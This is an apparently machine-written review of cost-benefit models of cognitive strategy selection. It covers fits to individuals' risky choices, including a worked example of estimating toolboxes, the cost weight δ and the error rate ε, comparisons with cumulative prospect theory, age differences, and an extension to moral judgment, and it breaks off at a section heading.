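Children's arithmetic tests the model over years instead of minutes. Ola Svenson and Kit Sjöberg found in 1983 that over their first three years of school, children first count on their fingers more often, then shift towards counting on from the larger number, and increasingly just remember the answer. Lieder and Griffiths simulated 200 children who each solved 1,000 problems with numbers from 1 to 5, and the same strategies rose and fell in the same order. The simulated children also came to rely on memory more for easy problems than for hard ones. Counting on from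 the larger number spread slowly, as it does in real children, but spread faster when the simulation included problems like 4 + 25, where it saves the most work. SCADS reproduces these trends about equally well, so the simulation shows that Lieder and Griffiths's model can be extended to children but not that it is the better account. SCADS also explains how children discover new ways of counting, whereas Lieder and Griffiths had to add these by hand after 90 and 95 problems.

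### What the researchers have to supply

The same is true of the other simulations. The model explains how people choose among strategies they already have, using features they already notice. Lieder and Griffiths chose both the strategies and the features. In risky choice, the features were easy to see in the problem, and a person could plausibly notice them before deciding how to think.

The features for Rieskamp and Otto's experiment are much harder to justify. One was the validity of the best attribute that separates the two options. Finding that attribute takes nearly all the work of TTB, which then only requires seeing which option it favours. Another was the difference between the number of attributes favouring each option, which requires looking at all of them. A person who already knew these features would save little time by choosing TTB, yet the model counts only the time that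 the strategy takes afterwards. The regress objection applies fully here, because the person would spend more time choosing a strategy than carrying it out.

Lieder and Griffiths regard the choice of features as one of the main limitations of their model, and hope that a network with several layers could learn the features from experience. Researchers have made more progress in finding strategies automatically. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* describes an algorithm that searches for good heuristics, including ones nobody had thought of, and reports a test of its predictions on more than 2,300 people.

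## How is the model fitted to one person's choices?

In 2017, Lieder and Griffiths mostly compared groups of participants with groups of simulated people, and they decided in advance which strategies the simulated people knew. Researchers later began fitting the model to individuals, which requires them to infer which strategies a person knows and how much that person minds using the slow ones, usually from only a list of choices between gambles.

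### The fitted rule

On each problem p, the person uses the strategy s in their toolbox that has the highest value of

r(s, p) − δ · c(s, p)

Here r is the expected value of the gamble that the strategy picks, and c is the number of elementary operations the strategy takes. The cost weight δ is how many units of payoff the person will give up to save one operation. It plays the same role as γ, but applies to operations instead of seconds. If δ is 2, a strategy that takes eight more operations than another is worth using only if its expected value is at least 16 units higher.

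*Investigating the mind's toolbox*, Science of Intelligence's description of a German research project on strategy selection, points out that people usually can't observe a strategy's accuracy or cost and have to infer them. Most of the individual fits omit this inference and assume the person already knows r and c for every strategy.

When there are only two gambles, the rule becomes very simple. Every strategy picks either the gamble with the higher expected value or the one with the lower. The person takes the worse gamble only if a strategy that picks it saves enough operations:

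δ × operations saved > difference in expected value

As with γ, dividing the difference by the operations saved gives the switching point for that problem.

### Adding strategies one at a time

Mohnert, Pachur and Lieder (2019), in *What's in the Adaptive Toolbox and How Do People Choose From It?*, estimated a separate toolbox for each person from eleven candidate strategies:

| Strategy | Which gamble it picks |
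|---|---|
| Minimax | The one with the higher minimum payoff |
| Maximax | The one with the higher maximum payoff |
| Least-likely | The one whose worst payoff is less probable |
| Most-likely | The one whose most probable payoff is higher |
| LEX | As most-likely, but ties go to the next most probable payoff |
| Equal-weight | The one whose payoffs add up to more, ignoring probabilities |
| Better-than-average | The one with more payoffs at or above the average of all payoffs |
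| Tallying | The one that is ahead on more of four counts: the minimum payoff, the maximum payoff and the probability of each |
| Probable | The one with the higher average payoff after dropping improbable payoffs |
| Priority heuristic | The one with the better minimum payoff or, if these are close, the better probability of the minimum, and then the better maximum |
| WADD | The one with the higher expected value |

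They left out another known heuristic because it always leads to the same choices as equal-weight, so no one could tell from a person's choices which of the two that person used.

The data came from an earlier experiment by Andreas Glöckner and Thorsten Pachur, in which 64 people chose between two gambles 276 times. Each gamble had two possible outcomes, with payoffs from −1,000 to 1,200. Participants made half of their choices in one session and half a week later. Mohnert and colleagues used all 138 choices from one session as a training set. They divided the other session into a validation set of 103 choices and a test set of 35. For each person, they then proceeded as follows:

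1. Find the single strategy that agrees with the most validation choices.
2. Try adding each of the other ten. For each pair, find the δ that agrees with the most training choices, then count how many validation choices the pair gets right with that δ.
3. Keep the best pair and try adding each of the remaining nine strategies in the same way. Continue until the toolbox contains all eleven.
4. Of the eleven toolboxes this produces, one of each size, keep the one that did best on the validation choices.
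5. Count how many of the 35 test choices it predicts.

They then swapped the two sessions, repeated the procedure and averaged the two test scores. Each person therefore has two estimated toolboxes, which may differ.

A toolbox chosen for doing well on 103 choices owes part of its score on them to chance. Its score on the 35 choices in the test set, which had no influence on the selection, is a fairer measure. But with so few choices, chance alone will often move one person's score by seven or eight percentage points, so the test scores are much more informative about the whole group than about any one participant.

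Adding strategies one at a time also means examining only 66 toolboxes per person, out of the 2,047 that eleven strategies allow. However, this procedure can miss the best toolbox if two strategies work well together but neither works well with the strategy chosen first.

Mohnert and colleagues also fitted a variant based on Lieder and Griffiths's learning model. Before their first real problem, the simulated people practised on 20,000 randomly generated pairs of gambles, using features such as the highest probability in each gamble and the range of the payoffs. They made each prediction by drawing three random samples from what they had learned. Mohnert and colleagues then estimated δ and the toolbox as before. They concede that random gambles are unlike the everyday decisions people practise on, which may be one reason this version predicted choices less well.

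### Searching every toolbox and allowing for errors

In *Older adults select different but not simpler strategies than younger adults in risky choice*, Bolenz and Pachur (2024) used the same eleven strategies but searched more exhaustively. They reanalysed the choices of 60 younger and 62 older adults on 105 problems, most of them between two risky gambles with two outcomes each. For each person, they tried all 1,815 toolboxes of one to seven strategies with every δ from 0 to 20 in steps of 0.1 and every ε from 0.01 to 0.5 in steps of 0.01, about 18 million combinations in total.

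The trembling-hand error ε is the probability that a person chooses the gamble their strategy did not pick. If S is the toolbox, the probability of choosing gamble A is

P(A) = P(A | δ, S) · (1 − ε) + P(B | δ, S) · ε

When the selected strategy picks A, the person takes A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. The likelihood of a person's choices is the product of their probabilities over all the problems, and Bolenz and Pachur looked for the combination that made this likelihood largest.

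Ties can arise at several points in the fitting. Some strategies can't separate two gambles and have to pick one at random, so Bolenz and Pachur simulated each strategy 100 times on each problem and averaged its payoffs and costs. When two strategies had equal scores, the simulated person chose between them at random, and Bolenz and Pachur averaged the log-likelihood over 100 runs. They preferred the smallest toolbox when several combinations of toolbox, δ and ε fitted a person equally well, and picked at random among any combinations still tied.

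ε was not part of the plan they had registered in advance. They added it because it considerably improved the fit, especially to how often people chose the gamble with the higher expected value. People who always carry out their strategies perfectly tend to choose too well, and the error-free simulated people of Mohnert and colleagues did in fact outperform the real ones. Changing a model after registering it gives researchers more freedom to reach the result they want, but Bolenz and Pachur also report the registered version, and it led to the same conclusions about their registered hypotheses.

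The likelihood sounds more refined than counting correct predictions, but here the two come to almost the same thing. If a toolbox and a δ correctly predict m of a person's n choices, the logarithm of the likelihood is

m · ln(1 − ε) + (n − m) · ln(ε)

For any ε below 0.5, this is larger when m is larger. Ties aside, the best toolbox and δ are therefore the ones that predict the most choices correctly, and the best ε is the share of choices they predict incorrectly. Including ε gives every choice a probability, so the fit can be compared with those of other models.

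Bolenz and Pachur fitted the model to all of a person's choices and, unlike Mohnert and colleagues, kept none back as a test. With so many combinations to try, some will fit by luck. If someone tossed a coin on all 105 problems, a single toolbox would match about half of their choices, but the best of 1,000 unrelated sets of predictions would match about 69, giving an ε of 0.34 instead of 0.5. The real toolboxes share strategies, so their predictions are related and the effect should be smaller, but a fitted ε will still tend to make people look more consistent than they are.

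### A fit worked by hand

Suppose a person makes the six choices below. Both payoffs of each gamble are equally likely, and the only candidate strategies are minimax, maximax and WADD.

| Problem | Gamble A | Gamble B | Expected values (A, B) | Person chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 or 30 | 60 or 18 | 35, 39 | A |
| 2 | 40 or 20 | 80 or 4 | 30, 42 | A |
| 3 | 50 or 30 | 100 or 20 | 40, 60 | B |
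| 4 | 60 or 20 | 126 or 18 | 40, 72 | B |
| 5 | 40 or 20 | 150 or 6 | 30, 78 | B |
| 6 | 60 or 40 | 80 or 4 | 50, 42 | B |

A person using minimax reads four payoffs, finds the lower one in each gamble and compares the two, which takes 7 operations. Maximax also takes 7. WADD takes 15, consisting of eight reads, four multiplications, two additions and a comparison.

Take the toolbox that contains minimax and WADD. Minimax picks A every time, while WADD picks B on the first five problems and A on the sixth. On problem 1, WADD earns 4 more points for 8 more operations, so the switching point is 4 / 8 = 0.5. On problems 2 to 5, the switching points are 1.5, 2.5, 4 and 6. On problem 6, both strategies pick A, so δ makes no difference. The number of correct predictions depends on δ as follows:

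| δ | Predicted choices | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | B B B B B A | 3 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | A B B B B A | 4 |
| **1.5 to 2.5** | **A A B B B A** | **5** |
| 2.5 to 4 | A A A B B A | 4 |
| 4 to 6 | A A A A B A | 3 |
| Above 6 | A A A A A A | 2 |

The best fit has an ε of about 1/6, because one choice in six is wrong, and a δ anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5. On Bolenz and Pachur's grid, nine values of δ would fit equally well, and they would report one of the nine at random. Narrowing the range would require giving the person a problem with a switching point inside it, such as one where B is worth 16 points more than A.

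The other toolboxes do worse:

| Toolbox | Best δ | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | Any | 2 |
| WADD | Any | 3 |
| Maximax | Any | 4 |
| Minimax and maximax | Any | 3 |
| Maximax and WADD | Above 1 | 4 |
| **Minimax and WADD** | **1.5 to 2.5** | **5** |
| All three | Any | 3 |

An exhaustive search finds the best toolbox here, minimax and WADD, but adding strategies one at a time would not. The second method would start with maximax, which predicts four of the six choices by itself, and adding any other strategy would not improve on that. The evidence for this toolbox is weak, though. With ε at its best value in each case, the six choices are only about three times as likely under minimax and WADD as under maximax alone.

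All three strategies together also predict fewer choices than two of them. This can happen because the cost–benefit rule requires the person to use maximax whenever it is in the toolbox and scores best on a problem. Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers, in *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models*, were concerned about "strategy sprawl", where researchers keep adding strategies until a toolbox can explain anything. In their model, each strategy's probability of use is fixed across problems, so an unhelpful extra strategy can have a probability near zero. The cost–benefit rule doesn't allow this, so larger toolboxes can still overfit but don't automatically fit better.

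### When different people make the same choices

Someone who chose A on all six problems may know only minimax, or may also know WADD but have a δ above 6, so that WADD is never worth the time. Both possibilities lead to the same choices, and more problems of the same kind would not distinguish them. The main difficulty in separating the toolbox from the cost weight is that a person who knows only quick strategies makes the same choices as a person who also knows slower ones but finds that they take too long.

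Bolenz and Pachur settle such cases by convention, preferring the smaller toolbox. A person who knows WADD but never finds it worthwhile is therefore classified as knowing only minimax. Since δ has no effect on someone with a single strategy, all 201 values from 0 to 20 then fit equally well, and the reported δ is a random number that averages 10. If one person in twenty had a one-strategy toolbox, these people would contribute about half a unit to the group's average δ, although their choices contain no information about how they weigh reasoning time against expected utility.

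A pair of heuristics can also produce the same choices as WADD. Minimax and maximax disagree on every problem in the example, so one of them always picks the better gamble. They take equally long, and the rule assumes the person knows which one is right for each problem. Someone with these two heuristics therefore chooses exactly as if they had worked out both expected values. A real person could hardly know which heuristic to trust without doing something like that calculation. The assumption of perfect knowledge makes combinations of heuristics seem more intelligent than they are, which is a good reason to treat the estimated toolboxes with caution.

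People's tastes can cause the same confusion. Suppose someone always studies every payoff and probability, but an extra point means less to them the more points they would already have. If their utility is the logarithm of the payoff, they will prefer whichever gamble has the larger product of its two payoffs. On the six problems, they will choose A, A, B, B, B and A, the same choices predicted for someone with minimax, WADD and a δ of 2. Yet this person never uses a shortcut and may not mind thinking at all. Cumulative prospect theory, the standard descriptive model of risky choice, also explains choices without shortcuts, by transforming the payoffs and probabilities with fitted curves.

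### Testing the method on simulated people

Researchers can test how well a fitting method works with a parameter-recovery test. They choose a toolbox, δ and ε for each simulated person, fit the simulated choices as if they came from real participants, and check whether the fit recovers the original values. Scheibehenne and colleagues used such tests for their toolbox models, and Bolenz and Pachur report one in the supplement to their article.

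A single overall recovery score would hide important differences between this model's parameters and between its strategies. ε should be relatively easy to recover, because every choice provides information about it. δ should be recovered well only for people whose toolboxes contain both fast and slow strategies, and only if the problems have switching points close to the true value. It can't be recovered at all for people with one strategy. Strategies that often disagree with the rest should be easiest to identify. Most-likely and LEX should be among the hardest to tell apart, since by definition they differ only when the most probable payoffs are tied.

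A recovery test also assumes that real people follow the model, including its account of errors. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* shows that estimates can be biased when they don't. In one of its simulations, how much people distorted probabilities varied from choice to choice. A model that assumed a fixed amount of distortion gave estimates of the distortion parameter that were too low at every value tested. As a result, simulated people who on average did not distort probabilities appeared to overweight small ones.

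The fits hold δ constant for each person. But if people's estimates of what their time is worth change as they gain experience, δ should change too. Part of that variation would then end up in ε, and the estimate of δ could be too high or too low, though nobody has worked out which.

ε itself is also a crude description of error, because it implies that people slip as often when one gamble is far better as when the two are nearly equal. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, allowed for this in a study where people predicted how an AI system would classify wines or mushrooms. For most of the strategies people could use to make these predictions, their model makes errors more likely when the evidence is weak, and adds a fixed 5% of purely random answers. They estimated the cost of time for each participant from 40 answers, along with one number for how easily the person forgets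 and another for how noisy their thinking is. In their simulations, raising any of the three lowered accuracy. A participant who often answers wrongly could therefore be impatient, forgetful or noisy, and 40 right-or-wrong answers may not be enough to say which.

### What δ measures

δ is an amount of payoff per elementary operation, so its size depends on how the researcher measures both. If the payoffs in the example were in dollars and someone rewrote them in cents, δ would rise from about 2 to about 200 without any change in the person. The count of operations matters just as much. Suppose a researcher decides that reading a payoff together with its probability is one operation, not two. WADD then takes 11 operations and minimax still takes 7, so the gap between them falls from 8 to 4. All the switching points double, and the best δ now lies between 3 and 5.

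The value of δ also depends on how fast the person thinks. If what people mind is losing time, slower people will have a higher δ, because each operation takes them longer. Older adults, for example, might have a higher δ just because they are slower, and not because they value their time more or are less willing to make an effort.

Mohnert and colleagues describe δ as a relative opportunity cost and link it to people's time and effort, while Bolenz and Pachur describe it as the weight a person puts on cognitive cost. The calculation is the same in both cases. A dislike of mental effort, a busy schedule and slow arithmetic would all raise δ, so we can't tell from choices alone which is responsible. Bolenz and Pachur add that counting operations is only a proxy for cost, since a probability may be harder to process than a payoff.

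Taking δ literally as the price of time can give absurd results. The average δ in each of Bolenz and Pachur's two groups was close to 2. If the payoffs were dollars and each operation took a second, people with a δ of 2 would value their time at $7,200 an hour. The payment scheme also affects what a given δ means, and the figure becomes more reasonable if people expect to be paid for only one of their choices. With 105 choices, each payoff would then be worth 1/105 of its face value, and the price of time would be about $69 an hour.

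Comparing people on different tasks therefore requires a conversion. Rawshan and colleagues measured utility as the probability of a correct answer and reasoning time in seconds, allowing one second for each item read and two for each calculation. A time cost of 0.01 on their scale means that a person would give up one percentage point of their chance of being right to save a second. To convert a δ of 2 to this scale, we need to know how long an operation takes and how much a correct answer is worth. If an operation takes one second and a correct answer is worth 100 units of payoff, the converted value is 0.02. Without those two numbers, we can't say which study's participants were more impatient. Comparing people's δ is much safer within one study, where everyone sees the same problems and the researchers count operations in the same way.

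### Data that would separate cost from toolbox

Response times could resolve some of these cases. If each operation takes a second, the person in the worked example should take about 7 seconds on problems 1, 2 and 6, where they use minimax, and 15 seconds on the rest. The person with logarithmic utility should take about 15 seconds on all six. Someone who uses minimax and maximax should take about 7 seconds on all six, even though their choices match WADD's.

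Real response times are harder to interpret, because people may also take longer when two gambles are nearly equally attractive. Hellmann and Pachur (2026), in *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?*, tested a model in which people gather evidence for each gamble until they have enough to decide. The model captured the link between choices and response times in some settings but not in others. They conclude that a full account must also include how people look up the information.

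Researchers can record what information people look at by hiding the payoffs and probabilities in boxes, as Payne and colleagues did, or by tracking people's eyes. Someone who uses minimax has no reason to look at the probabilities, whereas someone who uses WADD has to look at all the payoffs and probabilities. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues, 2013) used predictions about people's thought processes to compare rival accounts of risky choice. Bolenz, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Pachur have since analysed how younger and older adults search for information in a task that records which boxes they open with the mouse. Charging for each look also helps, because researchers then know part of the cost in advance and don't have to infer it from choices. In *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, people paid a fixed fee for every box they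 opened.

Someone who uses WADD even once must have it in their toolbox. Someone who never uses it may not know it or may find it too slow to be worth using, and in either case will answer quickly and ignore the probabilities. A researcher could tell these two cases apart by raising the stakes on a single problem. If every payoff in problem 5 were ten times as large, B would be worth 480 points more than A, and the switching point would rise from 6 to 60. A person who knows WADD and has a δ of 8 should now use it and choose B, while a person who knows only minimax should still choose A.

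## What have fits to individuals shown?

Mohnert and colleagues tested how well cost–benefit selection predicts individual choices by comparing it with simpler models of the same 64 people. They also compared it with cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which uses fitted curves instead of strategies. The curves transform payoffs and probabilities and make losses count for more than equal gains.

### Predicting the choices of 64 people

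These are the shares of choices each model predicted correctly, where guessing would get 50%:

| Model | What it assumes | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| WADD | Everyone always uses WADD | 65.8% |
| Best single strategy | Each person always uses one strategy, but people differ in which | 69.4% |
| Random draws from all eleven | Everyone picks a strategy at random on each problem | 57.5% |
| Random draws from a personal toolbox | Each person picks at random from their own toolbox | 65.7% |
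| Personal toolbox with fixed frequencies | As above, but a person can favour some strategies | 66.2% |
| Cost–benefit selection, known values | Each person uses the strategy with the best balance of payoff and cost on that problem | 73.3% |
| Cost–benefit selection, learned values | As above, but people predict payoffs and costs from the problem's features | 68.6% |
| CPT | Everyone weighs bent payoffs by bent probabilities | 76.9% |

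Giving each person their own best strategy, instead of assuming that everyone uses WADD, adds 3.6 percentage points, so people differ in how they choose. Among the models with random draws, replacing the full set of strategies with a personal toolbox adds 8.2 points, so it helps to know which strategies a person has. Knowing how often they use each one adds only another 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

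Choosing strategies to suit each problem then adds 7.1 points over drawing them at random, but this overstates the benefit. Random draws are easy to beat because their expected match rate is a weighted average of the individual strategies' rates, which can't exceed the best strategy's rate. Compared with each person's best single strategy, cost–benefit selection gains 3.9 points, or one or two of the 35 test choices.

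Even this smaller gain depends on people knowing in advance how well each strategy will do. When the simulated people had to predict each strategy's performance from visible features, as Lieder and Griffiths propose, accuracy fell to 68.6%, slightly below that of the best single strategy. This is a serious problem for the theory, because the version with learned predictions is the psychologically plausible one.

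The fault may lie in how the researchers set up the learning as well as in the random gambles that the simulated people practised on. Working out an expected value means multiplying payoffs by probabilities, which the model's weighted sums of features can't reproduce. Real people may notice more useful features than the model uses. So far, the results show that people's choices look somewhat as if they had weighed costs against benefits, but not that people learn to do this in the way Lieder and Griffiths describe.

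Mohnert and colleagues also compared the average expected value of the gambles people chose with each model's prediction. The participants averaged 130.8, and always using WADD would have yielded 149.0. Cost–benefit selection with known values predicted 143.4, the learned version 124.8 and CPT 113.1. CPT predicted individual choices best but greatly underestimated how well people chose. Mohnert and colleagues conclude that people may be substantially more resource-rational than CPT suggests. However, the toolbox with fixed frequencies came closest to the participants' average, at 126.8, and it involves no rational selection. Matching people's average performance is therefore weak evidence that they select strategies rationally.

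### What the toolboxes contained

The average toolbox held 4.3 strategies, and 60% of toolboxes held between three and five. WADD was in 80% of all toolboxes and minimax in 71%. Mohnert and colleagues infer that calculating expected values is a feasible strategy for people, at least when they choose between only two gambles with two outcomes each.

They also report that participants with WADD in their toolbox performed better than those without it, averaging 144.6 versus 140.5. Both figures are well above the overall average of 130.8, so they can't be averages of everyone's actual choices. They are close to the model's prediction of 143.4, so they may describe simulated choices. If so, the comparison shows only that the model predicts better performance with WADD, which is true almost by definition.

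People with a higher cost weight δ tended to choose gambles with lower expected values, and the rank correlation was fairly strong, at −0.58. This correlation follows partly from the way the model works. In the model, someone who has WADD in their toolbox takes the worse gamble only to save operations, so anyone who often takes the worse gamble tends to get a high δ. Testing whether some people choose badly because they are less willing to spend time thinking would require a separate measure of impatience.

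Together, δ and the size and content of the toolbox explained 27% of the differences in performance. But the analysis used 21 predictors for 128 toolboxes, two per person, and 21 random predictors would explain about 17% on average.

### Younger and older adults

Bolenz and Pachur used the model to study why older people make different risky choices from younger people. Their data came from an earlier experiment by Thorsten Pachur, Rui Mata and Ralph Hertwig, which compared people aged 18 to 30 with people aged 63 to 88. The older adults were less likely to choose the gamble with the higher expected value when all the payoffs were losses. They were also more willing to take the riskier gamble when the payoffs were all gains or a mix of gains and losses. These differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

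The older adults had scored lower on tests of reasoning and mental speed, so they might have been simplifying their decisions. Bolenz and Pachur tested five hypotheses:

| Hypothesis about older adults | Younger | Older | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| They use different strategies | – | – | 1.6 × 10<sup>163</sup> |
| They use simpler strategies (operations per choice) | 15.26 | 15.38 | 0.16 |
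| They have fewer strategies in their toolbox | 3.00 | 2.77 | 0.98 |
| They give more weight to cost (δ) | 1.81 | 2.20 | 0.36 |
| They make more errors (ε) | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the hypothesis is true than if the groups don't differ. A value of 0.16 means the data are about six times as probable if there is no difference, which is moderate evidence that older adults don't use simpler strategies. By convention, values between a third and 3 are inconclusive, so the study doesn't establish whether older adults have fewer strategies, give more weight to cost or make more errors. Bolenz and Pachur call these three results inconclusive, but their abstract says without qualification that older adults did none of these things.

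The result for δ is especially uncertain. The standard deviation of δ was over 3 in both groups, far larger than the difference of 0.39 between the groups' averages. Because people with only one strategy get a random δ that averages 10, three more such people among the 62 older adults would be enough to produce the whole difference.

There is much stronger evidence that the two groups used different strategies. By the model's estimates, younger adults relied more on minimax, the least-likely heuristic and the priority heuristic, while older adults relied more on maximax and equal-weight. This fits the older adults' greater willingness to take risks, because maximax and equal-weight favour riskier gambles when there is something to win. However, the enormous Bayes factor exaggerates the evidence, because the calculation treats each person's 105 estimated strategy choices as independent when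 they all come from a single fitted toolbox. The difference in strategy use was moderate, at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Bolenz and Pachur suggest that the groups differ in motivation rather than ability. The older adults reported more positive and less negative feelings, and these feelings accounted for about 30% of the age difference in risk-taking that the model attributed to strategies. A second dataset, from Sebastian Horn and colleagues, also showed no sign that cognitive decline was responsible. Older adults seem to use simpler strategies in tasks where they must learn a hidden structure, but here all the information was on the screen.

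The claim that older adults' strategies were no simpler also depends on probabilities being no harder to process than payoffs. Maximax and equal-weight use only payoffs, whereas the least-likely and priority heuristics also use probabilities. Older adults may therefore have saved effort that a count of operations doesn't measure.

It is also unclear how literally to take the estimated toolboxes. Mohnert and colleagues found WADD in most of the toolboxes they estimated, but it wasn't among the five strategies that Bolenz and Pachur's participants were estimated to use most. Both findings can be true, because a person can have WADD in their toolbox and rarely use it. But Bolenz and Pachur also preferred smaller toolboxes when several fitted equally well, and two quick heuristics can often stand in for WADD. Some of the differences between the studies may therefore come from the fitting methods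 rather than the people.

### How well the model fits

Bolenz and Pachur also fitted CPT to each person and compared the log-likelihoods, which are closer to zero for a better fit. The first row below adds what guessing would score:

| Model | Younger adults | Older adults | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | −4367 | −4512 | −8879 |
| Strategy selection | −3544 | −3692 | −7236 |
| CPT | −3025 | −3640 | −6666 |

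Both models do much better than guessing, and CPT does better than strategy selection. Over about 12,800 choices, the strategy model typically assigned a probability of 0.57 to the gamble the person chose, compared with 0.59 for CPT. The comparison does not adjust for each model's flexibility because, as Bolenz and Pachur explain, it is hard to count the free parameters of a model that selects a toolbox from a large set.

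Strategy selection achieves 94% of CPT's improvement over guessing for older adults, but only 61% for younger adults. Younger people's choices therefore contained a good deal of regularity that the strategy model missed.

When Bolenz and Pachur simulated each person's choices from the fitted model, the simulated choices matched the real ones only 62% of the time. This sounds much worse than the 73.3% in Mohnert and colleagues' study, but it mostly reflects how the simulation works. With an ε of 0.26, the selected strategy predicts a person's choice correctly 74% of the time. The simulated person also makes random errors, in 26% of choices, and these don't fall on the same problems as the real person's errors. The two choices match when both follow the strategy or when both depart from it:

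0.74² + 0.26² ≈ 0.62

The fairer comparison is therefore 74% with 73.3%, although Bolenz and Pachur's figure comes from the choices they used to fit the model and would probably be lower on new ones.

The fitted model reproduced differences between individuals better than it reproduced single choices. How often people chose the gamble with the higher expected value correlated at 0.91 with how often their simulated counterparts did, and the correlation for risk aversion was 0.79. The model was less successful with the age differences it was meant to explain. The simulated differences in risk aversion were about half as large as the real ones, and the simulated difference in choices between losses was too small to distinguish from zero.

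### Does a worse fit matter?

Bolenz and Pachur accept that CPT describes the choices better, but they argue that it gives no insight into the thinking behind them. CPT's curves summarise how a person's choices depart from expected value, without assuming that the person mentally distorts the numbers. A researcher can't use CPT's terms to ask whether older adults use simpler strategies. The strategy model has parameters for the possible answers, such as that older adults use fewer strategies or make more errors.

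Taken literally as a description of thinking, CPT also conflicts with what people do. Mohnert and colleagues point out that it implies people evaluate one gamble at a time, in the same way on every problem. Studies of where people look show that they often compare gambles on one attribute at a time and change their approach from problem to problem. CPT also applies only to risky choice, while Mohnert and colleagues add that the strategy model can be extended to other tasks, such as inferring which of two cities is larger, by changing the strategies and the rewards.

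The counterargument is that parameters describe a process only if the model has the process roughly right. If it doesn't, the fitting procedure will still find the toolbox and the δ that best reproduce the person's choices, however the person made them. Someone who studies every number but dislikes risk can look like someone who uses minimax to save time. CPT would describe this dislike of risk with a curve, which may be closer to the truth. Because CPT fits better, there is reason to suspect that the toolboxes are reproducing choices people made in some other way.

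This objection is particularly serious for comparisons between groups. The strategy model misses much more of the regularity in younger adults' choices than in older adults', so its estimates of younger adults' strategies are probably less trustworthy. Part of the apparent age difference in strategies could arise because the model fits older adults better.

A worse fit doesn't refute the strategy model, because a flexible curve can fit choices better than a roughly correct account of how people think. But a model that fits choices less well needs support from other data, and neither study used response times or records of what people looked at. Bolenz and Pachur identify a suitable test. If older adults rely on strategies that ignore probabilities, they should spend less time looking at the probabilities, whereas CPT makes no such prediction.

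### When the problems get harder

Mohnert and colleagues expected strategy models to do better on problems with many options and outcomes, where people have more reason to ignore information. Georgalos and Nabil (2023) examined this in *Heuristics Unveiled*, using data from six earlier experiments with 600 participants in total. For each person, they compared CPT with toolboxes of two to five heuristics, using a Bayesian method that penalises flexible models.

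The share of people whose choices a toolbox fitted better than CPT did ranged from 2% to 67% across experiments. It was higher in experiments with more complex problems, where people also used smaller toolboxes. The VOC rule would predict this, since calculating an expected value takes longer when a gamble has more outcomes, and one experiment used gambles with as many as 27. The pattern also suggests that the simple problems in the two main studies gave CPT an advantage.

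But Georgalos and Nabil didn't test the VOC rule itself, because in their toolboxes a person draws each heuristic with a fixed probability, whatever the problem, and there is no δ. They also discuss a less favourable result from Dale Stahl, who concluded in 2018 that when there is little data on each person, expected utility theory forecasts choices better than an overfitted toolbox. Georgalos and Nabil attribute much of this overfitting to the way Stahl estimated the model.

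### Fits in other settings

In Rawshan and colleagues' simulations of their 340 participants, who were predicting an AI system's classifications, people considered fewer attributes when the cost of time was higher. The model fitted the participants' answers better than simple machine-learning models in most conditions, but most of those rivals fitted worse than giving every answer a 50% chance. That baseline would score 55.5 on the BIC, where lower is better, and Rawshan and colleagues' model scored between 48.8 and 54.1. Their model also closely reproduced average accuracy in the different conditions, but it predicts one person's answers only slightly better than guessing, so it is hard to put much trust in the individual estimates of the cost of time.

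Other experiments raise doubts about what a fitted δ would measure. In *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, Philips, Pachur and colleagues asked 153 students how much they would pay to avoid side effects such as insomnia. The students then chose between medicines that might cause these effects, and between gambles that might lose them the equivalent amounts of money. In earlier studies of this kind, more people ignored the probabilities when choosing medicines than when choosing gambles. If they did so because strong feelings used up their mental capacity, time pressure should have widened the difference. But telling about half the students to answer as fast as possible did not change the difference in strategies. Philips and colleagues didn't estimate δ, but someone who ignores probabilities only when choosing medicines would probably appear to have a higher δ for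 those choices, which wouldn't show that their time had become more valuable.

People may also adjust their strategies less often than the fitted models assume. In Ngo, Cheyette and colleagues' *Strategy choice for physical reasoning is (partially) sensitive to cognitive costs* (2023), participants judged which way a balance beam would fall, either by imagining it or by using a simple rule. Some also had to hold visual information in mind, which made the beam harder to imagine. People with a heavier load throughout the experiment imagined the beam less often. But people whose load changed from trial to trial imagined it about as rarely as those whose load was always high, even on trials when their load was light. The cost–benefit rule implies that they should have switched back to imagining the beam on those trials.

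## Does the same trade-off describe moral judgment?

People also have quick and slow ways of deciding what is right. Someone whose friend asks if they liked a badly cooked meal can quickly apply the rule against lying, or spend longer working out whom a white lie would help or hurt. If people choose between these methods as Lieder and Griffiths propose, we would expect them to follow the rule when little is at stake and think harder when a mistake would be serious.

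*Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) describes the older dual-process theory of moral judgment, in which quick emotional reactions lead people to follow rules and slow deliberation leads them to weigh consequences. The two processes compete to determine the judgment. The newer proposal is that people choose between such methods by comparing what each would achieve with the time and effort it would take.

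### When a rule is worth questioning

Agrawal and Danks, in *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, work out when a person should stop to question a moral rule. Suppose that following the rule scores 0. Breaking it has a 50% chance of doing 2N units of good and a 50% chance of doing 2N units of harm, and the person can find out which by thinking for a while. If breaking the rule would do good, they break it. If it would do harm, they follow the rule and score 0 as before. Before subtracting the cost of time, thinking is therefore worth

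½ · 2N + ½ · 0 = N

If thinking costs 5 units, a person should follow the rule at once when N is 1 and stop to think when N is 100.

The rule's reliability matters too. If breaking it would do good only one time in twenty, thinking is worth 0.05 · 2N, or 0.1N. The stakes then have to be ten times higher before the rule is worth questioning.

Agrawal and Danks give the example of someone whose friend asks where their weapon is. Normally, a lie may hardly be worth considering. But if the friend has become ill and seems likely to hurt somebody, the possible benefit of lying far outweighs the time it takes to think about it.

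Agrawal and Danks mean the trade-off mainly as advice on how people should decide, but they also use it to explain a puzzling result. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told participants about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, with contraception, and feel closer afterwards. Participants condemned this but struggled to say why. Agrawal and Danks suggest that the rule against incest is so reliable, and there is so little to gain in this case, that questioning the rule isn't worth the effort. This explains a quick verdict better than a lasting one, because someone who has already spent several minutes looking for reasons can't be keeping to the rule just to save that time.

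### What would the others agree to?

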